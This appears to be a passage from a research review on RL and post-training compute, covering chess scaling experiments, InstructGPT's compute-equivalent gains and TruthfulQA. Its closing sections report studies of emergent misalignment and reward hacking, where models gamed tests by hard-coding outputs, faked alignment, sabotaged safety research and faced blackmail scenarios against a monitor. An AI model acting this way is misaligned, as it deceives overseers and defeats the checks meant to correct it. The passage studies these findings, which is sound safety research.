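The equation gives an exchange rate for small changes. Suppose a developer has a model of fixed size and can either pretrain it on slightly more tokens or give it slightly more RL. Let x stand for log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref. Extra RL raises R by g per tenfold increase. Extra tokens raise it by

∂R/∂log₁₀ T = f′(L) × ∂L/∂log₁₀ T + x × ∂g/∂log₁₀ T

The first term is the effect of a lower loss. (Both of its factors are negative, so their product is positive.) The second is the effect of a steeper RL curve. Dividing the whole by the effect of extra RL gives

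exchange rate = (f′(L) × ∂L/∂log₁₀ T + x × ∂g/∂log₁₀ T) / g(N, T)

At a fixed model size, pretraining compute is proportional to the number of tokens. An exchange rate of 3 therefore means that 1% more pretraining compute improves the score as much as 3% more RL compute.

The rate depends on the number of tokens because pretraining has diminishing returns. Shen and colleagues model the loss as

L = E + A/N^α + B/T^β

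No model can get its loss below E, and the other two terms shrink as parameters and tokens increase. In the chess data β is about 0.68, so a tenfold increase in tokens reduces the last term to about a fifth of its value (10^−0.68 ≈ 0.21). The next tenfold increase can therefore remove much less loss. By then g has also risen, which makes RL more valuable and lowers the rate further. But a lower loss also puts the model on a steeper part of f, which raises the rate.

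Model size affects both the numerator and the denominator of the rate, so a larger model can have a higher or lower rate. The amount of RL already used affects the rate through x, because a steeper RL curve brings a larger benefit in a longer run.

The numbers in the following table are invented. In each row, a tenfold increase in tokens raises g by 2 points. The second, third and fourth rows each change one thing from the first.

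| Model | Tokens | RL compute | Points from lower loss, per tenfold tokens | Points from steeper RL curve, per tenfold tokens | g, in points | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10^9 | 10^20 | 14 | 0 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Small | 10^9 | 10^18 | 14 | −4 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Small | 10^10 | 10^20 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 1.3 |
| Large | 10^9 | 10^20 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 4.0 |

The −4 in the second row corrects for stopping RL at 10^18 operations, because a model gets the full 14-point benefit only with 10^20 operations.

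The exchange rate varies even within one family of models on one task. A developer who measured an exchange rate of 3.5 on the first model and applied it to a model with ten times as much pretraining would overvalue further pretraining almost threefold.

### Dividing a training budget

With a fixed compute budget, more pretraining gives RL a better starting point but leaves less compute for RL. Shen and colleagues compared the measured scores at each total budget to find the best split. For the 20M model, RL's share at the best split rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. At small budgets, starting RL earlier did not make up for the weaker pretrained model. Once further pretraining began to bring smaller improvements, it was better to use more of the budget for RL.

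They then used the fitted equation to search many hypothetical splits. The best RL share rose from about 20% for the 50M model to about 28% for the 680M model, each at the budget where that size first became the best choice. Adding RL didn't noticeably change the best balance between model size and pretraining data.

We can also calculate the exchange rate from these shares. At the best split, moving a little compute from one stage to the other leaves the score unchanged, so the exchange rate equals pretraining compute divided by RL compute. If we ignore the small amount of compute used for fine-tuning, an RL share of 20% implies a rate of 4 (80/20), and a share of 28% implies about 2.6 (72/28). Ord's estimate of three tenfold increases in RL for each one in pretraining lies between these figures, but that may be a coincidence because the tasks and scale are so different.

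The implied rates are rough because quite different RL shares score within half a percentage point of the maximum. The range of these shares moves upward as compute grows, so the upward trend is better established than any particular percentage.

A 200M model generated the practice reasoning used to fine-tune every model size, so the 20M and 50M models probably benefited from pretraining that their own budgets don't include. Fine-tuning also omitted an intended adjustment for longer inputs, and this omission lowered scores, particularly for the smaller models.

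Theory gives some reason to expect RL to need good pretraining. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026) study a simple learner that makes a series of yes-or-no decisions and, as in the chess puzzles, gets a reward only if all of them are right. With six decisions, a learner that is right half the time gets a reward in 1.6% of attempts (0.5^6), and one that is right 80% of the time gets it in 26%.

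But in that model the best RL share doesn't always rise with the budget, and noisier fine-tuning labels favour RL. Although the learner is far simpler than a language model, the result is a good reason not to treat the rising share in chess as a general rule.

### A partial check in mathematics

Shen and colleagues also tested the pattern on ordinary language. They pretrained a 1B model on up to 200 billion tokens of mainly mathematical text and saved 14 versions along the way. They then gave each version the same fine-tuning and RL on mathematics problems. Versions with a lower pretraining loss again scored higher after RL, and versions pretrained on more tokens improved faster as RL compute increased.

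This result is encouraging but incomplete. All 14 versions had the same number of parameters, so they can't show how the exchange rate depends on model size. Shen and colleagues also didn't use them to find the best way to divide a compute budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

The chess runs used up to about 10^20 operations for RL, roughly 1/6,000 of the estimate for DeepSeek-R1. Chess also has a tiny vocabulary, requires no knowledge of the world, and allows results to be checked exactly. Shen and colleagues therefore don't offer their figures as predictions for language models. The general pattern more plausibly carries over, with pretraining affecting both the level that RL reaches and how fast it improves the model.

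### One attempt or sixteen

The results so far are for pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. Pass@k is the share it solves in at least one of k attempts. In the chess experiment, every model size kept improving on pass@1 with more RL. On pass@16, the 20M model improved sharply at first and then more slowly, but the larger models' scores stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. For those larger models, extra pretraining often raised pass@16 more than using the same compute for RL did.

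The same training therefore has two exchange rates, both calculated by dividing by the effect of extra RL. For the larger models, that effect is close to zero on pass@16, so the rate becomes very large, or meaningless if the score falls. A compute-equivalent gain has the same problem when its baseline is flat.

Which rate matters depends on how people use the model. Someone who asks a question once and can't check the answer benefits from a higher pass@1. A programmer with a reliable set of tests can generate sixteen programs and keep one that passes, so pass@16 is the better measure for that use.

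Some of the pass@1 gain from RL may have come from models learning to use an unfamiliar reasoning format, and so recovering accuracy lost in fine-tuning. Models fine-tuned to write out continuations scored lower on pass@1 than models fine-tuned only on the answers, though at larger sizes they scored higher on pass@16. Separately, Shen and colleagues found that pass@1 improved when they replaced the opponent moves in the model's reasoning with the correct ones.

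### Does RL draw out abilities or add them?

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in ordinary language models. They drew the strong conclusion that current RL methods make a model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach, but don't give it new ones.

They compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL models solved more problems when given a few attempts at each, but the original models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32B model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts before RL than after it. During another RL run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt (pass@1) but fell with 256 attempts (pass@256). On AIME, the original model could also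 solve nearly every problem that the RL model could.

With so many attempts, the original model could have guessed some answers, so Yue and colleagues read each model's solutions to 25 GSM8K problems that it had solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts. The original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the RL model for 23. The same crossover appeared on programming tests, which are very hard to pass by luck.

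Even on this view, RL still has much room to improve. All six RL algorithms tested left the model's pass@1 more than 40 points below the original model's pass@256. Unlike RL, fine-tuning on a stronger model's reasoning extended the range of problems a model could solve.

To see how RL affected individual moves in the chess experiment, Shen and colleagues estimated the probability a 50M model gave every legal move before and after RL, averaging over 128 chains of thought per position. On easy puzzles, the correct move was usually among the model's top three already, and RL made it more likely. On harder puzzles, RL more often raised a correct move from below 5% into the top three, but it also more often increased the probability of a wrong top-ranked move while the correct move stayed outside the top three.

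On one hard puzzle, the pretrained model gave about 95% of the probability to a wrong move and almost none to the right one. After 750 steps of RL, the right move was the most likely, although a different wrong move was also likely.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether RL had only sharpened the model's existing preferences. If it had, raising every move's earlier probability to the same power and rescaling should reproduce the new probabilities. The best-fitting power after 750 steps was 1.35, which means sharpening on average, but applying it removed only 17% of the difference between the two sets of probabilities.

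This shows that RL does more than sharpen uniformly, but it doesn't refute Yue and colleagues. A model that plays a move with 4% probability will play it at least once in 128 attempts more than 99% of the time, so by their standard the model could already find that move.

RL can raise the success rate on a whole puzzle by a much larger factor than on any single move. If a puzzle requires three moves and the model has a 4% chance of finding each, it solves the puzzle about once in 15,600 attempts. If RL raises each chance to 50%, it succeeds about once in eight. The model could already find each move before RL, but the full solution was too rare to be within practical reach. Whether solving the puzzle counts as a new ability depends on how many attempts are allowed.

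Controlled experiments suggest that RL can extend a model's abilities when the training problems are hard for the model but not out of reach. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, pretrained 100M-parameter models on synthetic word problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. On new problems of the same length, RL improved pass@1 but never pass@128. On longer problems, RL improved pass@128 by up to 42% when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally. RL on problems well inside or well beyond the model's range mostly made it more reliable at what it could already do.

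The success of RL also depended on what pretraining had covered. When Zhang and colleagues put the problems in a different setting, such as a school instead of a zoo, RL succeeded only if at least about 1% of the pretraining examples had used that setting. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar result for problems made of linked parts. RL taught a model to solve chains of three to five parts if fine-tuning had included two-part chains. Without those examples, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part separately. Other researchers have found that RL can teach models to combine skills they already have, so it remains uncertain how much preparation is necessary.

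These experiments may explain why Yue and colleagues saw no expansion. Pretraining already covers standard mathematics and programming well, so RL has less to add. More recent comparisons of released models have had similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5B model answered wrongly before RL and correctly afterwards. The original model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each. This is weak evidence about harder tasks, because the original model already got these problems right in about 24% of single attempts.

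Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 RL models with the reasoning models they had started from and divided each change in pass@1 into three parts:

- finishing an answer before the token limit
- being right once finished
- solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight attempts, minus those for which the reverse was true

The third part added at most 2.1 points on any of the four physics and mathematics tests. Of 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, about five remained in that category after Yang resampled or read the solutions. Under tight token limits, most of the change came from finishing within the limit, and the starting models closed most of that gap when given more tokens. Extra inference compute could therefore replace much of what RL contributed.

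There are two reasons for caution about Yang's result. First, the starting models had already learned from the reasoning of stronger models, which left fewer problems for RL to make solvable. Second, eight attempts are too few to show that a model can't solve a problem. But more attempts would probably shrink the third part further, which makes its small size more striking.

According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the ProRL project argues that longer RL can enable a model to solve some problems that the original model misses even with extensive sampling. Yang's results for a later ProRL model don't support this in physics, where the whole gain at the model's training limit came from finishing in time, but they don't rule it out for other tasks.

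On current evidence, RL on familiar kinds of problems mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. It can also extend them when the model has learned the component skills in pretraining and the training problems are only slightly too hard for it. A low exchange rate on pass@1 is compatible with either effect. We also can't infer from it where a model's values come from, because RL can change a model's aims while the model still uses abilities from pretraining to pursue them.

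## InstructGPT: a gain measured on a disposition

InstructGPT is a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Davidson and colleagues estimate its CEG on human preference at more than 3,900, the largest figure outside mathematics in their 2023 survey. People's preferences depend both on how well a model can answer a request and on whether it tends to answer at all, which is a disposition.

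### Demonstrations, a reward model and RL

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgements. The training had three steps:

1. **Demonstrations.** Contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them.
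2. **Reward model.** Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. A separate model learned to give each response a score that predicted these rankings.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The fine-tuned model answered 31,000 further prompts, and training strengthened the behaviour that the reward model scored highly.

If r(x, y) is the score for response y to prompt x, the reward model takes the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ to be σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ is again the logistic function. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. The RL step then maximises the average of

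r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

plus a constant times the log-probability of ordinary pretraining text. Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, and π₀ is the probability that it gave before RL. The β term penalises the model for moving far from its earlier behaviour, which makes it harder to exploit errors in the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues added the pretraining text because RL without it lowered scores on several language tests.

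Davidson and colleagues estimate from token counts that all this took 0.31% as much compute as pretraining, with 0.14% for the demonstrations and 0.17% for RL. OpenAI's own figure is higher, at 1.8%, based on 4.9 petaflop/s-days for fine-tuning and 60 for RL, against 3,640 for pretraining.

The pretraining text probably explains the difference. Ouyang and colleagues used eight pretraining examples for every response in the RL step. If each example filled the model's window of about 2,000 tokens, these examples would add 1.4% and bring the compute for RL close to OpenAI's figure. In that case, most of the compute in the RL step went into preserving what the model had learned in pretraining, and that compute made little difference to how much people liked the responses.

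### How the survey reaches 3,900

The contractors compared each model's responses with those of the 175B model that had been fine-tuned only on demonstrations. A model's score is the share of comparisons it won. Pretraining used the same number of tokens for every GPT-3 model, so each model's pretraining compute is proportional to its size.

Davidson and colleagues start from GPT-3 with a prompt that contains examples of following instructions. Fine-tuning on demonstrations improved on this by more than a 30-fold increase in size did, which is roughly the step from 6B to 175B. RL then added more than a 130-fold increase did, the step from 1.3B to 175B. Multiplying the two gives 3,900. (A footnote in the survey multiplies 4 by 130 instead and gets 520, which doesn't match the main text.)

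The estimate leaves out the gain from the prompt, which was also larger than the gain from a 130-fold increase in size. Multiplying the estimate by the prompt's CEG would give a total CEG above 500,000 relative to GPT-3 without the prompt.

Direct comparison supports a much smaller number than 3,900. People preferred the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3, even when GPT-3 was given the prompt, so the CEG is above 130 if larger plain models do better. The figure of 3,900 also requires assuming that the 175B model trained on demonstrations would match a prompted GPT-3 about 30 times its size. Nobody trained a GPT-3 that large, which would have more than 5 trillion parameters. The factor of 30 comes from a smaller model and may not hold at 175B.

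Multiplying the two gains also doesn't account for the diminishing returns that Davidson and colleagues suspect from combining enhancements. They call this measure overly optimistic too, because it is based on human preference, which the RL step optimised.

Ouyang and colleagues checked whether the models had merely learned the tastes of particular contractors. Other contractors, who had supplied no training data, preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This makes the improvement more credible, but it doesn't remove the objection, since only the later training aimed at the contractors' criteria.

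Another of their comparisons shows how much the aim of the training mattered. They fine-tuned the 175B GPT-3 separately on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks also phrased as instructions, using about a million examples from each. The resulting models were only about as good as GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt. People preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time, although InstructGPT's demonstrations covered only 13,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues point out that the public collections consist largely of tasks with easily scored answers, whereas OpenAI's customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and ideas.

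### What the number measures

A larger base model is better at predicting text, but that doesn't make it more likely to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues chose examples to illustrate this. The 175B GPT-3 was prompted in French for a story about a time-travelling frog and wrote three more story assignments. When prompted to explain what a list in a piece of code was for, it produced four options, as in a multiple-choice test. Both outputs are plausible continuations of text on the web.

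GPT-3 answered the question about the code roughly half the time, so it had at least some of the ability. The gain from the prompt is further evidence of this, because a prompt doesn't change the weights. Much of InstructGPT's advantage therefore seems to come from using abilities that GPT-3 already had.

In the log-linear formula, this makes the baseline slope b small, which makes the CEG very large. The figure of 3,900 mostly reflects how poorly additional pretraining gets a model to follow instructions. It doesn't mean that InstructGPT has as much knowledge as a model with 3,900 times the compute. It also doesn't measure how far the model's conduct moved, since the same change would have a smaller CEG if larger base models followed instructions better.

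Toxicity tests show more clearly what changed. An automatic scorer rated the 175B models' continuations of web text from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning more toxic text.

| Instruction in the prompt | GPT-3 | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.234 |
| Be polite and respectful | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.400 |

The training made the model more compliant, so it became less toxic or more toxic depending on the request. Without an instruction, its toxicity hardly changed. Model size also made almost no difference. GPT-3 scored 0.228 at 1.3B parameters and 0.231 at 175B, so there is no usable baseline for a CEG.

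### Little or no gain on language tests

On many standard tests, InstructGPT did no better than GPT-3, and on some it did worse. The table gives scores for prompts without worked examples. The scores are percentages except for translation, which has its own 100-point scale.

| Test | GPT-3 1.3B | GPT-3 175B | InstructGPT 1.3B | InstructGPT 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 54.9 | 78.1 | 55.2 | 80.7 |
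| SST (positive or negative opinion) | 59.2 | 89.8 | 81.2 | 90.0 |
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 52.0 | 64.3 | 45.5 | 59.9 |
| DROP (reading and simple arithmetic) | 17.7 | 27.5 | 14.7 | 15.2 |
| French to English | 30.7 | 38.9 | 25.8 | 34.3 |

HellaSwag provides a good baseline because GPT-3 gains about 11 points on it per tenfold increase in compute. The CEG is about 1.1 for the small model and 1.7 for the large one. People preferred InstructGPT's responses to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time, but it had barely improved at completing text.

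On SST too, the training apparently drew out an ability the model already had, even though the gain of 22 points gives the small model a CEG of about 34. Plain GPT-3 of the same size scored 84.2% when its prompt included worked examples, which is higher than InstructGPT's 81.2% without them.

DROP shows the same effect in the opposite direction. The 175B InstructGPT scored below even the 1.3B GPT-3, and the log-linear formula gives a CEG of about 0.002, as if post-training had destroyed almost all the benefit of pretraining. But with worked examples, InstructGPT scored 33.3 and GPT-3 scored 35.3, which raises the CEG to about 0.4, so InstructGPT had evidently kept most of the ability. DROP scores an answer by its overlap with a short target, so a model that has learned to reply in a different style can lose points even when it understands the passage.

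OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) describes a similar separation in a much stronger model. The base and post-trained models had nearly equal average exam scores, although they behave very differently in conversation. A CEG based on those exams would be close to 1, so a reader who saw only that number might conclude that post-training had done almost nothing.

The survey does credit InstructGPT with a CEG above 130 on two summarisation tests, one with news articles and one with Reddit posts. But in Ouyang and colleagues' results, each of the twelve models has the same score on both tests, to three decimal places. Since the tests use different documents, this is almost certainly a copying error, and at most one set of scores is real.

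Those scores measure the overlap between a model's summary and a reference summary. GPT-3 scored 0.182 at 1.3B, 0.197 at 6B and 0.196 at 175B, while the 1.3B InstructGPT scored 0.214. The improvement is modest, but the CEG is above 130 because GPT-3's score did not rise between 6B and 175B.

### TruthfulQA and the direction of scaling

The survey also gives InstructGPT a CEG above 130 on TruthfulQA. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the benchmark's 817 questions, which some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They suspected that a model trained to imitate human text would repeat such errors, and that a larger model would imitate them better. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered only "You smash a mirror," while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck.

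An answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" passes. Lin and colleagues therefore also report how many answers were both true and informative. Their results for GPT-3, as judged by people, are:

| Model size | True (%) | Informative (%) | True and informative (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | 37.0 | 72.7 | 14.2 |
| 1.3B | 31.9 | 86.3 | 19.3 |
| 6.7B | 23.6 | 95.5 | 19.3 |
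| 175B | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |

Truthfulness fell steadily as models got larger. The combined score rose at first and then stayed flat, because larger models gave fewer evasive answers but more false ones.

Lin and colleagues produced 437 of the 817 questions by dropping drafts that the largest model, the 175B GPT-3, consistently answered correctly. This selected against that model, but it was also less truthful than the smallest model on the other 380 questions. Truthfulness fell similarly with size in another family of models that played no part in the filtering.

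Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the decline well. Larger models did better when Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, so a model can be more accurate on trivia and still be more likely to repeat a superstition.

The direction also depends on the prompt. Ouyang and colleagues tested GPT-3 and InstructGPT with a prompt of sample questions and answers, with an instruction to avoid myths and say "I have no comment" when unsure, and with both together. Models trained to judge the answers gave these scores, in per cent:

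| Score | Prompt | GPT-3 1.3B | GPT-3 175B | InstructGPT 1.3B | InstructGPT 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Samples | 31.2 | 28.4 | 29.7 | 71.2 |
| True | Instruction | 34.0 | 57.0 | 35.5 | 81.5 |
| True | Both | 33.5 | 43.8 | 32.2 | 61.0 |
| True and informative | Samples | 19.3 | 25.1 | 28.5 | 68.9 |
| True and informative | Instruction | 21.2 | 22.6 | 33.9 | 49.4 |
| True and informative | Both | 21.8 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 31.5 |

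With the instruction, the larger GPT-3 scored 57% on truthfulness, against 34% for the smaller one. Its combined score hardly rose, so it was mainly better at declining to answer. Scale had made it better at being careful when asked, but no more likely to be careful unprompted.

The survey's CEG requires the 1.3B InstructGPT to beat the 175B GPT-3. It does so in three of the six rows, ties in one and loses in two. The most troubling row is the top one, where post-training lowered the small model's score from 31.2% to 29.7%, but it still beat the 175B GPT-3's 28.4%. A mechanical reading of that comparison gives the post-training a CEG above 130.

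The case is stronger for a variant trained without the added pretraining text, whose 1.3B model beats the 175B GPT-3 in all six rows. InstructGPT itself improved a great deal at 175B, by 43 points in the top row. The problem is converting the gain into compute, not the claim that post-training can make a model more truthful.

### WebGPT's figure of 220

The survey puts the CEG of WebGPT, the web-browsing version of GPT-3, above 220 on TruthfulQA. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) reports that all three sizes of WebGPT beat every size of GPT-3, both at giving true answers and at giving answers that were true and informative. The largest GPT-3 took about 220 times as much compute to train as the smallest WebGPT, which has 760 million parameters.

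This bound is valid only if plain models improve with compute, and on TruthfulQA they didn't. When scaling brings no improvement, any enhancement that helps at all beats scaling, whatever range of model sizes is tested. If OpenAI had built a GPT-3 a thousand times larger that scored just as poorly, the same reasoning would have given a CEG above 220,000. WebGPT's figure of 220 exceeds InstructGPT's 130 only because WebGPT's smallest model was smaller.

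Fitting a line doesn't help. The best WebGPT model gave true answers to 75% of the questions, and true and informative answers to 54%. The following table compares those scores with Lin and colleagues' results for the 175B GPT-3, with the baseline fitted through two GPT-3 models.

| Score | Models used for the baseline | GPT-3's change per tenfold compute | CEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 350M and 175B | −6.2 points | about 10^−9 |
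| True and informative | 350M and 175B | +1.5 points | about 10^24 |
| True and informative | 1.3B and 175B | −0.5 points | about 10^−69 |

None of these numbers means anything, although the improvement itself is large.

It also reflects more than a change in disposition. WebGPT could look up evidence, and it wrote several answers (four for the smallest model and 64 for the largest), from which a reward model chose the best. Nakano and colleagues also had people judge WebGPT's answers but used an automatic judge for GPT-3's, so the two sets of scores aren't perfectly comparable.

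Post-training also changed the effect of scale. Larger WebGPT models gave true and informative answers more often than smaller ones, which was not the case for GPT-3. The table above shows the same pattern for InstructGPT. Once training had made a model more inclined to give accurate answers, a larger size helped it find them.

Pretraining data may matter too. In an appendix on newer models, Lin and colleagues report that scores on a multiple-choice version rose again among the largest models. One of these was Gopher, whose developers had filtered its pretraining text more heavily for quality. Scores therefore don't always fall as pretrained models get larger. But the rise was very slow, and a straight line through the InstructGPT results would reach only 48% at 10^20 parameters, compared with 95% for people.

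### The survey's own exclusions

The survey's rule against tests of fairness, alignment or safety comes from a list in its Appendix A, which also excludes tests scored by a language model.

The figures for preference and TruthfulQA are hard to reconcile with this list. Ouyang and colleagues present preference ratings as their main measure of how "aligned" their models are, and they group TruthfulQA with toxicity and bias tests as measures of an aspect of safety. Language models also scored the TruthfulQA answers in their table and GPT-3's answers in the WebGPT comparison. Davidson and colleagues report no CEG for toxicity or bias, so they seem to have applied the rule to those tests but not to preference or TruthfulQA.

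There is a case for including the InstructGPT and TruthfulQA figures, because both measures mix capability with disposition and the rule excludes only tests that are less related to capabilities. A true and informative answer takes knowledge, and people prefer responses that are clear and correct as well as obedient. Still, the largest figures come from disposition, which pretraining barely affects. A strict reading of the rule would remove InstructGPT's 3,900 and both TruthfulQA figures. The survey's broader finding, that most enhancements are worth more than a fivefold increase in compute, doesn't depend on them.

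A test's subject isn't a reliable guide to what the test measures, however. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested whether models could use written feedback to remove offensive words from a sentence. Success depended almost entirely on model size, even though the subject suggests a test of values. GPT-3 succeeded 1% of the time at about 350M parameters and 38.5% at 175B. InstructGPT scored 1.6% and 35.6% at the same sizes, so the CEG at 175B is about 1 or slightly below. The task requires a precise edit, which the small models could rarely make regardless of their disposition. Before calculating a CEG, it is more useful to check whether plain models improve steadily with compute on the test than whether the test is about safety.

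## Experiments that measured behaviour and values before and after training

InstructGPT's scores mix capability with disposition. A cleaner approach is to test disposition directly, before and after training, and compare the model with a control that had similar training without the suspected cause of any change.

### Emergent misalignment from insecure code

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The term "emergent misalignment" now means any case in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in general.

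Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the result at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated a secure and an insecure answer to each request, so the two training sets differed only in the answers. They also wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers.

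The researchers tested the models on 44 unrelated questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. An answer counted as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. A wish for more power didn't count. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers read a sample from every model they classed as misaligned.

Every set of wrong answers produced misalignment, and no set of correct answers did. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, running a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Wrong advice caused more misalignment than insecure code, and subtle errors caused slightly more than obvious ones.

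The proportion of bad data also mattered. With 6,000 examples in total, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were wrong, but insecure code had to make up 75% of the examples before misalignment appeared. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so the effect is more than a loss of trained refusals.

Reinforcement learning also produced misalignment. Wang and colleagues rewarded o3-mini, a small reasoning model, for inaccurate answers in four areas, and it became misaligned in many of them. A reward is a single number, which gives a model far less information about how to behave than a written example does. Wang and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning may have used a representation of misaligned behaviour that the model already had.

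These tests reveal little about capability. Wang and colleagues checked that answers were coherent, and they describe concurrent work in which a 14-billion-parameter model was misaligned 40% of the time and coherent 99% of the time. But coherence requires little capability, and measuring it doesn't give a CEG. A test of secure programming wouldn't show whether capability had changed either, because a model that has learned to write insecure code would score badly even if it still knew how to write secure code.

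One pass through the 6,000 examples would take roughly 0.00003% of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, assuming 500 tokens per example (3 million in total) and 10 trillion pretraining tokens. OpenAI hasn't published the real figure, but even if this estimate is too low by a factor of 100, the share is only 0.003%, compared with at least 0.31% for InstructGPT's training.

The size of the effect depends on the model. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) found that fine-tuning the open model Olmo-32B on insecure code raised its average misalignment score by only about 4%.

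### What the fine-tuning changed inside the model

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into many separate features. They trained it on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data and obtained 2.1 million features. They then took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after the bad fine-tuning and strengthened or weakened each one to see how the model's behaviour changed.

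The feature with the most control over misalignment, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other influential features respond to sarcasm.

Their explanation is that pretraining on human text teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a malicious character because doing so makes those answers more likely. That character also has views on many other subjects, so the model's behaviour changes on those subjects too.

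Later work also suggests that the training mostly amplifies what is already present in the model. According to *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), only 7% to 27% of features changed in activity after fine-tuning, and a small fraction of them accounted for most of the change. Features for manipulation, sarcasm and role-play became more active, while features for refusal and empathetic language became less active.

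*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tests the causal claim more directly. It identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that exist before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking those directions during fine-tuning prevented broad misalignment. Adding them to the model without the harmful fine-tuning was enough to produce broad misalignment, and the effect grew as they were added more strongly.

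This doesn't prove that the directions came from pretraining, because the model had already been through some post-training. The paper lists a check on the base model as future work. There is good evidence that fine-tuning used an existing structure, but weaker evidence about when the model acquired it.

### How little training reverses it

Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that fine-tuning on insecure code had made misaligned and fine-tuned it on secure code. After 35 small training steps, which they count as 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were still misaligned, a single ambiguous case. By the earlier estimate, this took about a fiftieth of the compute used for the fine-tuning on insecure code.

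Retraining on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving misalignment at 0.5%, even though the advice had nothing to do with code. But the model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so that narrow habit could outlast the broad misalignment. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours hadn't returned to their original level after 180 steps.

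The persona-subspace paper reports that the disposition remained after every direct edit to the weights following training. The findings may still be compatible, since further training can alter a model in ways those edits did not. Wang and colleagues also limit their claim to this type of misalignment.

### Cheating with and without permission

Reward hacking means earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025) studied it in coding environments the company used for real training. The models learned about the available cheats from a prompt or specially written documents, and RL then rewarded them for cheating.

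The models became misaligned well beyond coding. They pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research. Anthropic found that three measures helped: preventing the cheating, adding varied safety training, and telling the model during RL that cheating was acceptable. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes the last, known as inoculation prompting, as the most reliable of the measures Anthropic tested.

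Outsiders can't rerun the experiment because Anthropic hasn't released Claude's weights or those environments. Jose and Stastny built an open version at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They took 103 programming problems and made the tests wrong, so an honest solution would fail. A model could pass by, for example, ending the program before the tests ran or hard-coding the expected outputs.

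They compared three conditions, with five RL runs in each:

- The system prompt described the cheats, and the environment allowed them.
- The environment was the same, but the prompt added that cheating counted as "aligned behavior" in this case.
- The researchers had patched the environment so that the cheats didn't work.

The overall misalignment score was the average of ten measures. Eight came from an automated auditor, which scored conversations on eight kinds of bad behaviour, and two came from staged scenarios. In one scenario, the model could use blackmail to stop the installation of a system that would monitor its internal activity. In the other, it worked as a trading assistant and could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking financial rules.

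Misalignment rose as the models learned to cheat. Models that had permission to cheat also learned to, but their misalignment scores were very similar to those of models that never learned to cheat.

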